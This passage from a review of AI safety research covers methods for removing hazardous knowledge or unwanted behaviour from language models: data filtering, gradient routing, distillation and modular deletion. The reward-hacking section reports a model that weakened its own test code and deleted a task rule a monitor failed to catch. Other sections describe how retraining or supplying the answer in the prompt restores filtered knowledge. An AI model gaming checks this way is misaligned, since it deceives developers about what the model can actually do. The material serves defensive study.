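Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels on a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. That is 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish, a ratio they call the leakage. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. With a filter, it would be 100% by definition, because every document the filter misses trains the model normally.

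Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much stronger gradients in the reserved weights than English text, as expected from absorption. But Spanish and English are easy to separate because they have mostly different words. A paragraph on infection in an article about a war would be a harder test. The Wikipedia experiment must have included many such passages, but their number is unknown.

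### Leaving the data out

Data filtering is the natural standard to compare these methods against, because a model can't store text it never saw. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list related to hazardous biology, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to recheck such documents in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

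The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities, but the tests used, multiple-choice questions and predicting the last word of a passage, could miss damage to long reasoning. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activity on hazardous text.

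Filtering also involves a trade-off between recall and false positives. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who wants to catch almost all the hazardous documents therefore has to discard a lot of harmless science.

A model can still use a fact that was kept out of its weights if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining followed by a prompt containing the answer. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness.

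### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Developers must plan filtering and routing before the model learns the unwanted knowledge, but they can apply distillation to a finished model. Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tried an idealised form of unlearning by training a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of retraining still brought the information back. But when a student with random starting weights learned to imitate a teacher that had undergone unlearning, it acquired the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted ability.

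This fits the view that ordinary unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of deleting it. A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that the teacher retains but doesn't output never reaches the student.

The main drawback is having to train another network. To make this more practical, Lee and colleagues add noise to a copy of the unlearned model and use the damaged copy as the student, so it presumably keeps some of what the teacher learned. They also point out that developers often distil their models anyway, in which case the only extra step is applying unlearning to the teacher first. The evidence on robustness is more limited than for filtering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the distillation experiments covered models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining.

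### Larger models and several subjects at once

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each model had four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module, but only sometimes the shared weights. A developer can then delete any combination of modules from one model, instead of training a separate model on filtered data for each combination.

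The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that a model trained on all the text needed to reach the same error. A ratio of 0.60 on virology means that a model with modules deleted predicts virology text as well as the full model did 60% of the way through training. With complete labels, deleting modules gave about the same results as filtering. When half the text had no labels, a 400-million-parameter model with modules deleted scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.85 and 0.99 for filtering.

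The researchers used children's stories to test what a model loses when the separation is stricter, varying how often text on the removable topics could train the shared weights.

| Shared weights learn from these topics | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

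Every score rose as the separation weakened. The developer has to choose how much separation to use, much as Greenblatt's researcher must choose a threshold for a list of features, though here no components are missing from the list.

The gap between the removed subjects and the full model widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject and measured success by the error in predicting text. In the pruned models, this error could change little even when harder abilities failed, so the loss on difficult tasks could be larger than these ratios indicate.

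### Routing a behaviour instead of a subject

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, measured whether models could still solve problems after the removal. They targeted reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way the developer didn't intend. They froze the original network and added two small sets of neurons, one for wanted behaviour and one for cheating. Attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating trained only the second set, and other attempts trained both. The researchers deleted the second set at the end.

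They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to combine given numbers into a target value. The model also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could cheat by weakening the test. The monitor caught tests that always passed but missed other tricks, such as deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. When the researchers only penalised flagged attempts, the model switched to deleting that rule in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the ablation and almost never afterwards. On a version of the task that left no room for cheating, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

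This counts against the easy-task claim, since the ablation left a task requiring several steps of arithmetic intact. It is weaker evidence about missed copies, because the tricks that the monitor couldn't see never became common during training, which left the chosen neurons little to absorb. Those tricks probably stayed rare because the model was already earning full reward with the visible one. In some of the six simpler tasks that the researchers gave a much smaller model, both kinds of cheating appeared during training, and deleting the neurons suppressed both.

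The model often performed worse on the wanted task than it did when trained with a penalty. Ward and colleagues suggest that some useful skills ended up in the neurons they deleted, because unflagged attempts train both those neurons and the ones they kept. When they left out the extra training that prepares the model to work without the deleted neurons, performance on the wanted task fell to nearly zero in two of the six tasks.

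They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labeled. After the ablation, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30%. The two models solved about the same number of tasks honestly. The original network was frozen and could already cheat, so the ablation can't have erased that ability. The result shows a weaker tendency to cheat, and it comes from a single training run per method.

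### Properties without labels and knowledge with two uses

All these methods need someone to recognise at least some examples of the unwanted property. In Marks's example of truth and popular belief, no labelled statement separates the two, so routing couldn't send one to the chosen weights without the other. Feature selection after training can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but routing can't, because the developer has to decide what to route before the model learns it.

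Absorption helps when the unlabelled examples resemble the labelled ones. In the experiments with stories, Spanish and the four technical subjects, the researchers removed labels without regard to content. Real labellers would miss obscure or disguised cases more often than obvious ones. Ward and colleagues used a monitor with a consistent blind spot, but they acknowledge that their method fails if what the chosen neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. Their evidence for absorption was also weak, because the gradients separated less clearly than in the Spanish experiment.

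Better labels wouldn't solve the problem of shared knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help one person create a vaccine and another design a deadly pathogen. If both tasks depend on the same facts about how viruses infect cells, deleting those facts makes the model worse at both, while keeping them preserves part of the hazardous ability. Cloud and colleagues accept that some such losses may be unavoidable and claim only that routing might reduce them.

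The results on children's stories give a rough estimate of how much a model can learn about a topic from stories on other topics. Filtered models that had never trained on a topic still had a compute ratio of 0.78 on it, because most of what they needed to predict its stories, such as grammar and the usual course of a plot, also appears in stories on other topics. Deleting the topic's module gave almost the same ratio, 0.77.
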